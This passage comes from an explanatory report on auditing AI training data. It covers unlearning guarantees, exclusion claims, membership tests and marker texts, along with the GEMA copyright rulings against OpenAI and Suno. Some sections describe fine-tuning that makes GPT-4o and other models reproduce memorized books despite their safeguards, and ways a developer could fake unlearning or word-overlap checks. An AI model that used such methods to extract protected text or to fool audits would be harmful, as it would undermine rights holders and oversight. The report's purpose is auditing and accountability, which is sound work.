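| The model no longer encodes the item | A copy obtained by any means, or a probability that general predictability can't explain | That the item is still there, but never that it is gone |
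| The model matches one trained without the item | A consistent difference from retrained models | Whether the two differ in the behavior tested, if a retrained reference exists |

A filter that blocks every copy of an item stops a service from outputting it, but the model's weights still encode it. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a novel behaves differently from a model trained without that novel, which would probably give a wrong answer instead of refusing. Even a model that matches one retrained without the item might still output it, because a model can sometimes complete a passage that was never in its training set.

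### Retraining and cheaper methods

Exact unlearning usually means removing the item and its near-duplicates from the training set and retraining the model from scratch. For a large model, this is far too expensive to repeat for every request. SISA reduces the cost by dividing the training set into parts and training a separate model on each. The models produce answers jointly, and a deletion request requires retraining only the model whose part contained the item. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

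Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights to get close to what retraining would have produced. One method records how each batch changed the weights during training, then subtracts the changes made by the batches that contained the item. This can't be exact, because the item also affected every later step. Other methods train the model to make the item less likely, or continue training only on the remaining data.

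Some approximate methods come with a mathematical guarantee, called certified unlearning. Training involves chance, so retraining twice gives two different models, and the guarantee compares probabilities. For any result that a test of the model could give,

Pr(result from the unlearned model) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from a retrained model) + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If δ is zero and ε is 0.5, a result that occurs with 2% of retrained models can occur with at most 3.3% of unlearned ones. Most of the proofs require a mathematically simple kind of training problem, which excludes neural networks. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, count only a handful of recent methods without this restriction.

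### Why the final weights can't prove it

A developer cannot prove that an item was unlearned by showing that training without it could have produced the model's weights, because training with the item can produce nearly the same weights. Each training step moves the weights by the average of the changes that the items in a small batch would produce separately. A batch of two items that would change a weight by 2 and 4 changes it by 3, and so does a batch whose items would change it by 1 and 5. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed for standard models and datasets that batches without a given item can closely reproduce the effect of batches that contain it.

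If a model's original weights could also have come from a training set without a given item, the developer could leave the model unchanged and claim that the item was unlearned. This possibility undermines any definition of unlearning based only on the final weights.

A training log can't prove that data was unlearned. The log lists saved versions of the model and the data used between them. A checker can rerun each step and see whether it leads to the next version, within a small tolerance for rounding errors. A match shows that the listed data could have produced the model, but not that it did. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a developer can support is that it ran a particular unlearning algorithm in a way that outsiders could inspect.

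Later work suggests that such matches almost never happen by accident. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) derives a limit on how much of the space of possible data could substitute for a given item. The limit is roughly ε^((d − r)/2), where ε is now the tolerance of the check, d is the number of dimensions of the data, and r is the number of directions in which the data can change with little effect on training. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a difference of 100 between d and r, the limit is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A randomly chosen item would essentially never pass, so substitutes have to be engineered.

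The argument therefore matters most when the developer may be dishonest. Comparisons with retrained models are still useful. If an unlearned model gives a chapter a far higher probability than several ordinary retrained models do, the unlearned model still shows that chapter's influence, even if some contrived sequence of other data could have led to the same weights.

A zero-knowledge proof can make the unlearning process itself checkable. It shows that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private data involved. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and adds defenses against two known ways of substituting data in the record. But the proof covers only the items the developer was asked to remove. If the training set contains another copy that nobody listed, the model may still reproduce the text even if the developer ran the algorithm correctly.

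### The procedure

A before-and-after audit uses the same tools as an ordinary memorization audit, but the comparison adds some requirements.

1. Fix the items, prompts, number of outputs and matching rule before the developer changes the model. Keep some prompts secret, since a developer who knows them all could block just those.
2. Measure the original model. An item that it never reproduced can't show a decrease. Select the items with one set of outputs and use a second set as the "before" measurement. Otherwise, items that made the list partly by luck will seem to improve even if the developer did nothing.
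3. Repeat the test on the changed model, with the same settings and with new outputs for the controls. Suppose the change makes every generated picture blurry. All similarity scores will fall, and a copied picture may drop below the old threshold while still scoring far above every blurry control.
4. Test the decrease for each item, and check how much the controls changed. An item that was just above the threshold before and is just below it now may hardly have changed at all.
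5. Compare the result with a retrained reference if there is one, preferably with several, because retrained models differ from each other.
6. Check that the model still works. A model that produces only noise will pass any test for copies.

Small samples can make the item-by-item test inconclusive. Suppose a prompt produced three copies in 20 outputs before the change and none in 20 afterward. If the change had no effect, all three copies would still fall in the first 20 outputs by chance about 12% of the time.

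A model retrained without the data is often unavailable for comparison. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) says that definitions of unlearning based on such a model are generally not auditable, and proposes a statistical criterion for the unlearned model's outputs that doesn't require one. But retraining can be practical when the data was used only in fine-tuning, because the developer can start from the base model and repeat just the fine-tuning without that data.

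### Suppressing copies in Stable Diffusion

In 2026, Majhi and Bagchi applied most of these steps to four methods for preventing Stable Diffusion 1.4 from copying its training pictures. None of the methods removes data or changes the weights. One inserts four random words into the prompt, and another inserts four random numbers. The third reduces, during generation, the influence of the words that trigger copying. The fourth adjusts the numbers that encode the prompt until an early sign of memorization falls below a target. Majhi and Bagchi tried it with a standard target and a stricter one.

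They regenerated every picture, including the controls, from the same random starts. The table shows how many of the 61 candidates passed the per-image test based on median similarity, and how many the benchmark's fixed rule flagged because at least one output scored above 0.5.

| Method | Certified | Flagged by the fixed rule | Outputs above 0.5, of 1,811 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 | 447 |
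| Random words | 11 | 22 | 171 |
| Random numbers | 10 | 22 | 181 |
| Reduced attention to trigger words | 6 | 17 | 114 |
| Adjusted prompt, standard target | 0 | 21 | 73 |
| Adjusted prompt, stricter target | 0 | 9 | 21 |

With the adjusted prompts and the standard target, the median test found no copied pictures and the fixed rule found 21. Both results can be right because the method had reduced frequent copying to occasional copying. The median measures what a prompt usually produces, while the fixed rule needs only one close match. The typical flagged picture scored above 0.5 in about 8% of its outputs, which is enough to trigger the rule but too few to affect the median.

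Probably few, if any, of the flagged pictures are false alarms. Without any of the methods, only one of 2,365 control outputs passed 0.5, a rate that would produce about one false alarm among 1,811 outputs. The maximum-similarity version of the per-image test would count the remaining copies more reliably.

The researchers tested directly whether copying decreased, because the loss of certifications alone doesn't prove it. All 36 originally certified pictures had lower median similarity under every method. If a method had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of 36 falls would be 1 in 2³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The typical fall ranged from 0.26 to 0.43, depending on the method, while the controls changed by less than 0.01. Selecting high-scoring pictures can't explain a change this large.

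It was hard to predict which pictures would remain certified. Nine pictures stayed certified with both random words and random numbers, but before the change they had been no more similar to the model's outputs than the pictures that dropped out. Stronger suppression also affected ordinary prompts more often. The program adjusted 42% of the control captions under the stricter target, compared with 6% under the standard one.

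These numbers are good evidence for claims about what the model usually outputs, but useless for claims about what it encodes. The weights were identical in all six rows of the table, so anyone who ran the model without the added protection would get the copies back. An audit can therefore find zero certified pictures even when the model has unlearned nothing.

Ordinary further training may not remove the copies either. Majhi and Bagchi also tested RealisticVision 5.1, which others fine-tuned from a later version of Stable Diffusion. They certified 30 pictures, 29 of which were among the 36 certified for version 1.4.

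### Why silence is weak evidence

Finding no copies after unlearning may only mean that the auditor generated too few outputs. If a method reduces the chance of a copy from 20% to 0.2%, 100 outputs will contain none about 82% of the time, but 10,000 would contain about 20 copies on average.

An auditor who has a language model's weights can compute the probability of a passage directly instead of sampling until it appears. Suppose the probability of a 50-token passage falls from 0.1 to 10⁻¹² after unlearning. Sampling is then unlikely to produce the passage, but if comparable passages that the model never saw have probabilities around 10⁻²⁰, the model probably still encodes this one. A probability far below those of the unseen passages is also suspicious, since it suggests that the developer trained the model to avoid this particular text.

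A model can also produce unlearned text again when it is prompted differently or trained further. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) cites several studies in which supposedly forgotten facts came back in these ways, in some cases after only a little training on unrelated text. This suggests that some unlearning methods suppress information without removing it. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) reports that a model passed standard checks but still output text planted in its training data.

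In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made text return on a large scale by fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. The models then reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including unbroken passages of more than 460 words. The prompts contained no text from the books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone brought back text from books by more than 30 other authors.

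The fine-tuning data can't have supplied this text. Fine-tuning on artificial text led to almost no copying, so the effect depends on the kind of text used. Most likely, the models had memorized the books during their original training, and fine-tuning weakened whatever had kept them from reproducing the text. The developers had not claimed to unlearn these books, so the experiment tests output safeguards rather than unlearning. But it shows how much text a model can still encode even when it seldom reproduces any.

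An auditor with access to the weights can test whether a deleted passage is still encoded by fine-tuning the unlearned model and a reference model retrained without the passage on the same unrelated text. If the passage returns only in the unlearned model, that model probably still encoded it. If it returns in neither, the evidence for unlearning is stronger, though fine-tuning on other data might still bring it back.

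### Membership tests

A membership test uses a model's response to an item to judge whether the item was in the training set. Many evaluations of unlearning count an item as forgotten when such a test classifies it as a non-member. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that this is a mistake. The test is trained to distinguish ordinary members from ordinary non-members, but an unlearned item is neither, because the model first learned it and was then trained to unlearn it. The test may therefore wrongly classify the item as a non-member when the model has not forgotten it.

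Their alternative estimates how far a group of unlearned items has moved from typical members toward typical non-members. It uses the model's internal responses to each item, and treats the unlearned group as a mixture:

unlearned items ≈ (1 − ρ) × members + ρ × non-members,

where ρ is the share that looks like non-members. In a simplified version with one number per item, suppose members average 10, non-members average 2 and unlearned items average 4. The estimate of ρ is then (10 − 4) / (10 − 2), or 75%. The actual method also compares how the responses vary, and it repeats the calculation on resampled items to show how stable the estimate is. It avoids the usual cost of training dozens of extra models for comparison, and the team reports that it outperformed the membership tests they tried.

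The mixture doesn't fit well with the argument that led to it, because if unlearned items can differ from both members and non-members, no mixture of the two groups describes them properly. If a method overcorrects and the unlearned items average −3, for example, the simplified version would give a result of 100% forgotten, even though the items don't look like ordinary non-members either. The result also describes the unlearned items as a group, so a person whose data is among them can't tell whether the model has forgotten hers.

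### Auditing the unlearning algorithm

Instead of testing one finished model, an auditor can run the unlearning algorithm many times on data whose history is known. Sarmasarkar and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Set aside some batches of data, and add a random half of them to the training set.
2. Train a model, then use the algorithm to unlearn all the batches that were added.
3. Look only at the unlearned model and guess which batches had been in the training set, skipping the doubtful ones.
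4. Repeat with new random choices, and count the correct guesses.

After perfect unlearning, an auditor's guesses should be right about half the time. If the auditor averages 17 correct guesses out of 20 over many runs, the algorithm leaves traces of the data. The auditor can convert the count into a lower bound on ε, the number in the certified guarantee, and so show that a promised value is too low.

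They tested several algorithms on small images and Shakespeare's text. Two algorithms with mathematical guarantees gave very low bounds, consistent with those guarantees. For methods without a guarantee, including further training on the remaining data, the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. A guarantee with ε = 50 offers no protection, because it would allow a result to be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely with the unlearned model as with a retrained one.

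A high bound is strong evidence against a method, but a low one doesn't confirm that the method works, since a better auditor might guess more accurately. The test is also stricter than many data owners need, because the auditor knows the model's starting weights and the order of the training data, and may detect that a batch was present without being able to recover any of its text. The test requires many training runs, which would cost too much for a large model. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a developer ran the algorithm on a particular person's data.

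### A proposal for auditable unlearning

Tiwary and colleagues propose that a developer should be able to produce evidence for each deletion request. Their audit takes the log probability of each token in an answer under the original model, subtracts its log probability under the unlearned model, and averages the differences across the answer. If a token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the difference is about 2.1. The average should be large for deleted data and close to zero for everything else.

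They judged eleven unlearning methods by four criteria:

- Auditability: the developer can distinguish deleted data from retained data by this gap or a similar measure.
- Leakage: an outsider who sees only the replies can't tell which data someone asked to delete.
- Forgetting: the replies no longer contain the deleted facts.
- Retention: the model still answers other questions correctly.

The main test used questions about invented authors, whom the models could have learned about only in fine-tuning. None of the eleven methods met all four criteria, but four methods met three. Of those four, three lost too much of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. The other had learned to give replies such as "I'm not sure I can answer that", which can reveal that someone had asked for a deletion.

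The criteria conflict because a change large enough to serve as evidence may also be visible to outsiders. Tiwary and colleagues propose two additions that work with any of the methods. When the gap is too small, they train the unlearned model to widen it, aiming for an average of at least 6 on deleted answers. At that level, a token typically keeps about 1/400 of its original probability. To hide the gap from users, the service then replies with the original model and uses the unlearned model only to detect deleted content. It rejects a flagged reply and tries again up to three times, avoiding words from the rejected drafts.

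This improved the average score on every criterion for the largest model tested on the questions about invented authors. On a collection of news articles, the retention score fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because the deleted and retained articles shared many names and phrases and the service rejected correct answers.

The proposal gives an inspector something to examine, but it is weak evidence that the data is gone. The developer trains the model to produce the gap that the audit measures, so a large gap mainly shows that this training worked. The service still runs the original model, whose weights encode the data, and in effect only filters its output. If the audit flags every draft, the service returns the one with the lowest score. The developer computes the evidence, so an outsider has to trust its figures or inspect both models. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that even retraining from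 scratch can't demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer.

### When suppression is enough

For some purposes, it may not matter what the weights encode. A publisher may only want a chatbot to stop giving its articles to readers. If the developer keeps the weights private, a filter that catches the copies solves this problem. It also costs much less than retraining and is less likely to damage the model's other abilities. Liu and colleagues say that courts in recent fair-use rulings have relied on such safeguards being adequate, but Liu and colleagues think their own results undermine that reliance.

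Suppression is a poor solution when other people can download the weights, because they can run the model without the filter. It may also fail when a company lets customers fine-tune its model. And it doesn't satisfy someone who wants a developer to stop using her medical records, even if no user would ever see them.

A developer that relies on suppression should say so and not call it unlearning. The auditor should then test whether copies ever reach users of the complete service, including its filter, and report the highest similarity as well as the typical one. The test has to include both ordinary requests and deliberate attempts at extraction, and the auditor should repeat it whenever the developer changes the model or the filter.

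## Checking a claim that data was never used

An exclusion claim is a developer's statement that certain data was never in the training set. It matters to an author who refused to license her novel, and to anyone who relies on test scores, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being able to answer new ones. An auditor can check the claim by searching the training set the developer declared, or by testing whether the model reproduces the data. A search can support the claim if the declaration is trustworthy, while testing the model can refute the claim but does little to confirm it.

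### Searching the declared training set

A search that finds no copies supports a claim that data was never used only if the search would have found a copy, the declared collection is complete, and the developer trained this model on it. The auditor can check the first condition with planted copies. The other two are harder to check because they concern data that may lie outside the collection. For example, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would hold training data, notes that a developer could train a model on privately scraped data first, continue training on the trust's data, and declare only the second stage.

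A claim that data was never used is easiest to check when the training set is public. Barmina and colleagues could index everything that the developers of Comma and OLMo 3 had published for pretraining. A match in such an index shows directly that the text is in the collection, without statistical estimation. An author can look up her own sentences, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the search.

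Even when a developer publishes its training data, outsiders take its word that the model was trained on those files and nothing else. A false declaration would be risky when so many people can study both the model and the data, which is a good reason to trust the developer but not proof. The auditor also has to check which stages of training the published files cover. Searching a pretraining collection can't show whether a work appeared in the conversations a developer later used to turn the model into a chat assistant.

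### Proving what went into training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to replace trust with a check. They call any procedure that convinces an outsider which data produced a model a proof of training data. An ordinary training log can't do this, because other data could lead to the same weights. Their protocol makes such substitutes much harder to find. The developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and the checker then takes three steps:

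1. Check the starting point. The developer must compute a hash of the whole dataset before training, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character changes. Together with a number the developer picks, the hash determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Replacing a single document afterward would produce a different order, which would no longer fit the checkpoints.
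2. Test for recent memorization. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For 1% of the items in each stretch of training, the checker measures how much better the model predicts them than fresh text. This advantage should jump at the first checkpoint after the stretch.
3. Rerun some stretches of training and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones.

The new tests in the first two steps take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Rerunning training takes much more, so the checker can do it only for a few stretches that look suspicious or are chosen at random.

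In experiments with a small GPT-2 model, the protocol detected when a developer had joined two training runs together or skipped part of the declared data. It was worse at detecting undeclared additions, which would make a claim that data was never used false. The memorization test can't find them because the checker doesn't know which items to test. Adding 50% more data of the same kind to one stretch of training, or 5% of a different kind, changed the weights by a suspicious amount, and a rerun confirmed the problem. But a novel of 150,000 tokens would make up only about 0.03% of a stretch in that experiment. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't catch small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations.

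An exclusion claim names the disputed item, which is an advantage the experiment didn't use. A checker with all the checkpoints could run the memorization test on the novel itself and look for a sudden improvement. A novel contains hundreds of passages, so even a weak signal in each might add up. Nobody appears to have tested this on a single book, and the model might also improve because it had just trained on a batch of reviews or similar novels.

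Later work has tried to check every step of training while using zero-knowledge proofs to keep the data private. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request computations on the committed data, which could include searching it for a particular novel. *ZKPROV* (2025) lets a developer prove that a model was trained on a particular approved dataset, but this doesn't by itself rule out the use of other data. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as expensive and difficult to deploy at scale for routine training of large models.

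In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Liu and Sharma avoid most of this overhead. During training, their program records a fingerprint of each batch of data and of the weights before and after the model learns from it. The program links each record to the previous one so that nobody can change an old record unnoticed. It also reruns a random 1% of the updates. On models with up to 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19% slower. The program also reliably detected added data, which the statistical tests of Choi and colleagues had often missed.

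This is a large improvement, but the experiments dealt with amounts of data large enough to plant harmful behavior in a model, whereas a whole novel can fit into one batch. If an altered update can be detected only by rerunning it, rerunning 1% of updates gives a 1% chance of catching a single altered update. The chance reaches 95% only if the developer alters 299 of them. The fast version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording program. The record begins with the starting weights, so if those came from an earlier model, it can't show what that model had learned.

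Liu and Sharma say the method also needs open training data to expose a false claim that an item was withheld. When only the weights are open, they list a narrower check of whether evaluation questions were in the training data. A company that keeps its training set secret could still make many claims about what it excluded that outsiders can't verify.

### How much a failed extraction shows

Testing the model doesn't depend on what the developer declares, but it is better at showing that data was used than that it wasn't. In the Wikipedia test described earlier, Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B reproduced 0.74% of 50-token suffixes from its training set, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. A match is therefore about 18 times as likely for text in the training set as for text outside it, while a failure to match is almost equally likely for both (99.26% and 99.96%).

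Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability that the developer used a passage. That probability rises to about 95% if the model reproduces the passage and falls to 49.8% if it doesn't.

Testing more passages helps, at least in theory. If the model reproduces each included passage with probability 0.0074, and the results are independent, the chance that it reproduces none of n included passages is

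(1 − 0.0074)ⁿ.

| Included passages tested | Chance that the model reproduces none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% |
| 50 | 69% |
| 200 | 23% |
| 404 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

If all 200 passages had been in the training set, an auditor who tested them would thus still find nothing almost a quarter of the time. Testing 404 passages would reduce that chance to 5%.

An auditor with access to the weights can use the probability of each suffix instead of requiring an exact match. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 2.74% of the Wikipedia passages passed this test, so 108 passages would be enough instead of 404. The test is more sensitive but also produces more false alarms. With 200 passages that the model never saw, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 18%.

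Real passages are not independent, because a model tends to memorize a great deal of some works and almost nothing of others. Passages from one novel share its popularity, its number of copies on the web and the way the developer removed duplicates. Suppose that a model reproduces half of the passages in 1.48% of works and none in the rest. The average is still 0.74%, but if the auditor draws 200 passages from one included novel, the model will reproduce none of them about 98.5% of the time, and testing 404 or even 4,000 would hardly change this.

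Llama 3.1 failed almost completely on *Killer Instinct* even though the novel was in its training data, so an auditor who took that failure as support for an exclusion claim would have been wrong. Drawing passages from many unrelated works makes the results closer to independent, but they then support a claim about the whole collection rather than one author's book. The 0.74% rate is also specific to one model and to Wikipedia, which many websites copy. The rate could be much lower for private emails or an obscure novel.

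### Completing text that the developer removed

A successful extraction has its own complication. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* tests what happens when a developer really does remove a passage before training:

1. The experimenters trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The largest had 2.8 billion weights.
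2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them, and checked whether greedy decoding produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 passages.
3. They removed those passages from the training set. The mildest filter deleted only exact copies of all 50 tokens. Stricter filters deleted any 50-token stretch that shared 20, 10 or just five consecutive tokens with one of the passages.
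4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

The new models still completed about 40% of the removed passages after exact filtering and about 1% after the strictest approximate filtering. The first model had completed all of these passages, so the percentages don't apply to unseen text in general. The results were similar across model sizes.

Exact filtering deleted 0.05% of the training tokens, while the five-token filter deleted 31%. A developer that applied the five-token filter to every book it was asked to leave out would probably lose too much training data.

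Near-duplicates explain many of the surviving completions. For example, a genealogy site uses the same introduction for every surname, so deleting the page about one family leaves many others from which a model can learn the wording. The experimenters searched the original training set for near-duplicates of some randomly chosen surviving completions and found them in every case. Other passages survived in shorter pieces, which the milder filters had left in place.

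As the filters became stricter, a larger share of the remaining completions were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which models trained on different data could often complete too. The experimenters found no case in which a model had generated a long, original passage that matched the removed one by chance. Coincidence is therefore a poor defense for a developer whose model reproduces a distinctive page of a novel.

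The same paper shows that people can game a definition of membership based on word overlap. The experimenters fine-tuned models on altered material that conveyed a recent text without sharing any long run of tokens with it. The models could then complete the text, sometimes exactly, and larger models generally did better. A dishonest developer could therefore teach a model a text, search the training set by the agreed rule, and truthfully report no overlap.

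These results bear on Cooper and colleagues' objection that near-duplicates count as members. Under their definition, an item is a member if the training set contains any sequence within a chosen distance of it, such as five token edits. On this view, the surname page was never fully removed, and a model that completes it has memorized it.

The objection is convincing for ordinary near-duplicates, but it doesn't fully address material deliberately altered to avoid an overlap rule, which can differ from the original by more than a few edits. A looser rule would catch more of this material but would also match unrelated text. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership an inherently fuzzy concept and recommends that definitions also consider where data came from and how developers processed it. That seems right for claims that data was excluded, since a file's history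 can show that it is a rewritten novel when no comparison of words would.

An exclusion claim also has to say what the developer excluded:

| Claim about a novel | What the training set could still contain |
|---|---|
| We did not use the publisher's file | The same novel from another website |
| We did not use any 50-token passage from it | A copy with a small change every few lines |
| We did not use any near-duplicate of a passage | Detailed summaries or heavily altered versions |

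### Quotations, synthetic data and inherited weights

A developer can keep a book out of its training set and still train on parts of it, because reviews, fan sites and study guides quote popular novels at length. A few extracted passages therefore don't identify the source, as with Phi 4 and Ta-Nehisi Coates's essays. Many long passages from all over a book, including pages that nobody quotes, are much stronger evidence that the developer used a complete copy.

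Copies can also enter a training set less visibly through synthetic data, meaning training data that another model generated. Suppose an image generator produces a near-copy of a photograph it memorized, someone posts the image online, and a second developer collects it to train a new model. The second training set now contains a near-duplicate of the photograph, even though the photographer's file was never in it. A developer that relies on synthetic data therefore needs to know what the first model memorized, or to search the generated items as well as the original ones.

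Zhao, Meintz and colleagues (2026) show in *MGI* that membership tests often misclassify a model's own outputs as training pictures. This happens because both fit the model unusually well. An owner who finds a near-copy of her photograph online and tests that version could get a positive result only because the model generated it.

Researchers took 169 pictures that an image generator called RAR-XXL had memorized and tried to tell each original from the model's version. The existing methods they tested ranked an original and a generated picture correctly only 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own method achieved 97.5%. It uses the part of the generator that compresses and reconstructs pictures, because a picture that has already passed through this part usually loses less the second time. The method requires access to the model's components, so a picture's owner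 can't use it if they can reach the model only through a public website.

The third route is inherited weights. A model built from an existing one can reproduce data that appears nowhere in its developer's own files. RealisticVision 5.1, for example, is a community fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which continues the training of version 1.4. This probably explains why 29 of the 30 pictures that Majhi and Bagchi certified for RealisticVision were also on their list for Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the two lists were unrelated, they would share about 18 pictures on average.

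The overlap doesn't prove inheritance by itself, because separate models can memorize the same items when they share training data. Two small models that the researchers trained separately on the same 200 pictures copied 109 pictures in common, compared with 83 expected by chance. The fine-tuners could have trained on the copied photographs again, but inheritance is the simpler explanation because fine-tuning started from weights that already encoded them. If so, the fine-tuners could truthfully say that they never used these photographs, even though their model copies them.

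The language model DFM Decoder continues the training of Comma. Its developers used about 10 billion tokens of Common Pile (roughly 2% of the collection) in this later stage. An auditor who searched only the data from the later stage would miss most of the data used in the earlier training. A claim that data was never used to train such a model should therefore specify its starting weights and cover the training data of every earlier model it was built from.

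### Why a membership test can't prove use

When attempts to extract an item from a model fail, a membership test can still detect that the model fits the item unusually well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that such a test can't provide convincing proof of training. The item's owner would have to show how often the test gives a positive result for the same item when a model has not trained on it. To measure that directly, she would need many versions of the model that differ only in leaving out her item. She doesn't know the rest of the training set, and retraining a large model even once would cost far too much.

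Comparing her item with others under the existing model doesn't solve the problem, because the others may differ from it in ways unrelated to training. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their own test is a form of membership inference and has the same weakness. A long extracted passage is still much better evidence than a slightly raised score, because modest differences between books can't easily explain a probability 100,000 times higher than any in the control book.

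Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that even the strongest tests often give positive results for non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagine an auditor who accuses a company before a judge. The company responds by running the auditor's test on similar items that it didn't use, and many of them also test positive. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can detect a group of similar items that a model has memorized, but can't reliably identify which ones the developer used.

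### Marker texts

Randomization solves the problem of controls. Before publishing a work, its owner can insert a marker text, often called a canary, and keep comparable markers unpublished:

1. Write 1,000 markers by the same random procedure, for example as short strings of unrelated words.
2. Choose one by lot and put it in the published work. Keep the other 999 secret, and deposit the full list and the choice with someone trustworthy.
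3. When a new model appears, calculate how probable it finds each of the 1,000 markers.
4. Use the 999 unpublished markers as controls to calculate a conformal p-value for the published one.

If the published marker never influenced the model, the chance that it outscores all the others is 1 in 1,000, regardless of how the model tends to score markers. Because the published marker was chosen at random, the others are perfect controls. An owner who tests a novel she published years ago has no such controls.

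Pictures can be tested in a similar way. Majhi and Bagchi describe tests in which an owner prepares two marked copies of an item and publishes one at random. Suppose a photographer does this for 20 photographs and later guesses, from the model's responses, which version of each she published. If the published versions had no influence on the model, each guess would have an even chance of being right, and she would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. An owner can also embed a data watermark, a subtle statistical signal spread across many items, and look for it in a model's outputs.

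These methods have to be in place before training, so they can't settle disputes about existing models. A developer may also remove strange strings when it cleans its data. A positive result shows that the marker reached the model, but the marker could have come from a copy on another website or through weights inherited from another model. If the published marker gets an ordinary rank, the developer may still have used the work, because models don't memorize everything that appears once in their training data.

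A developer can make a negative result better evidence for an exclusion claim by letting an outside auditor plant markers in data it openly uses. These markers should be of the same kind, and repeated as many times, as those in the supposedly excluded collection. Suppose the test detects half of the markers in the openly used data but none of ten in the other collection. If the developer had used both in the same way, and each marker's result were independent, all ten would go undetected about once in 1,000 cases. Random markers in unrelated documents fit the independence assumption better than passages from one novel. The developer mustn't know which strings are markers, because it could delete them and train on the surrounding text.

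## How courts and regulators use the evidence

Plaintiffs in more than 100 pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright, and Lemley and Cooper note that most of these suits concern the use of copyrighted works for training. Until November 2025, courts had paid little attention to the trained model itself. Then two courts, ruling a week apart, reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training data. A court in Munich found copies of song lyrics in the models behind ChatGPT, while the High Court in London found no copies of photographs in Stable Diffusion. The courts applied different laws, but they also had very different evidence.

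### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in reply to simple requests. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics and decided that the texts were too long and complex to match by coincidence. It ruled on November 11, 2025 that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court treated this memorization as a reproduction in its own right, separate from the copies in the chatbot's replies. The court considered it irrelevant that the model stores only probabilities.

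The court reasoned as an extraction audit does, except that it relied on the text's length and complexity to rule out coincidence, where an auditor would use controls. That is reasonable for a whole lyric but would be riskier for a short chorus made of stock phrases.

Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs, because simple prompts had produced them and OpenAI had chosen the training data. If GEMA had pasted in half of each lyric and asked for the rest, OpenAI could have argued more plausibly that the user caused the copying.

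The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and in its outputs. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) adds that OpenAI must disclose the related revenue and pay damages, and could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation. The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case went to the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

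### Six songs in a music generator

On July 31, 2026, the same Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose program generates music. The case concerned six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno did not dispute that it had trained version 3 of its model on them, so GEMA did not have to prove that they were in the training set. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* says the model reproduced the songs in response to relatively simple prompts, which led the court to conclude that it had memorized them.

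According to the law firm CMS, Suno argued that the outputs came mainly from GEMA's prompts. The court disagreed, finding that storing the songs in the model infringed GEMA's reproduction right and that giving them to users infringed another right. An auditor could test an argument like Suno's by writing similar prompts for songs the model had never trained on. If those outputs matched their songs just as well, the prompts would explain the result. A prompt that contains a song's lyrics can explain why the output has the same words, but it can't easily explain why it has the same melody.

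The court ordered Suno to stop using the songs, disclose revenue and pay damages, but JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* describes the judgment as not yet enforceable. Suno said it disagreed with the judgment and was considering an appeal. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues still described the judgment as not final. It may face closer scrutiny than the OpenAI ruling because, according to Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation*, the German judges also made findings under US copyright law.

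GEMA won both cases with a handful of famous works. It didn't have to show how often the models copy, and the results don't establish whether the models memorized the rest of GEMA's catalog.

### Photographs and watermarks in Stable Diffusion

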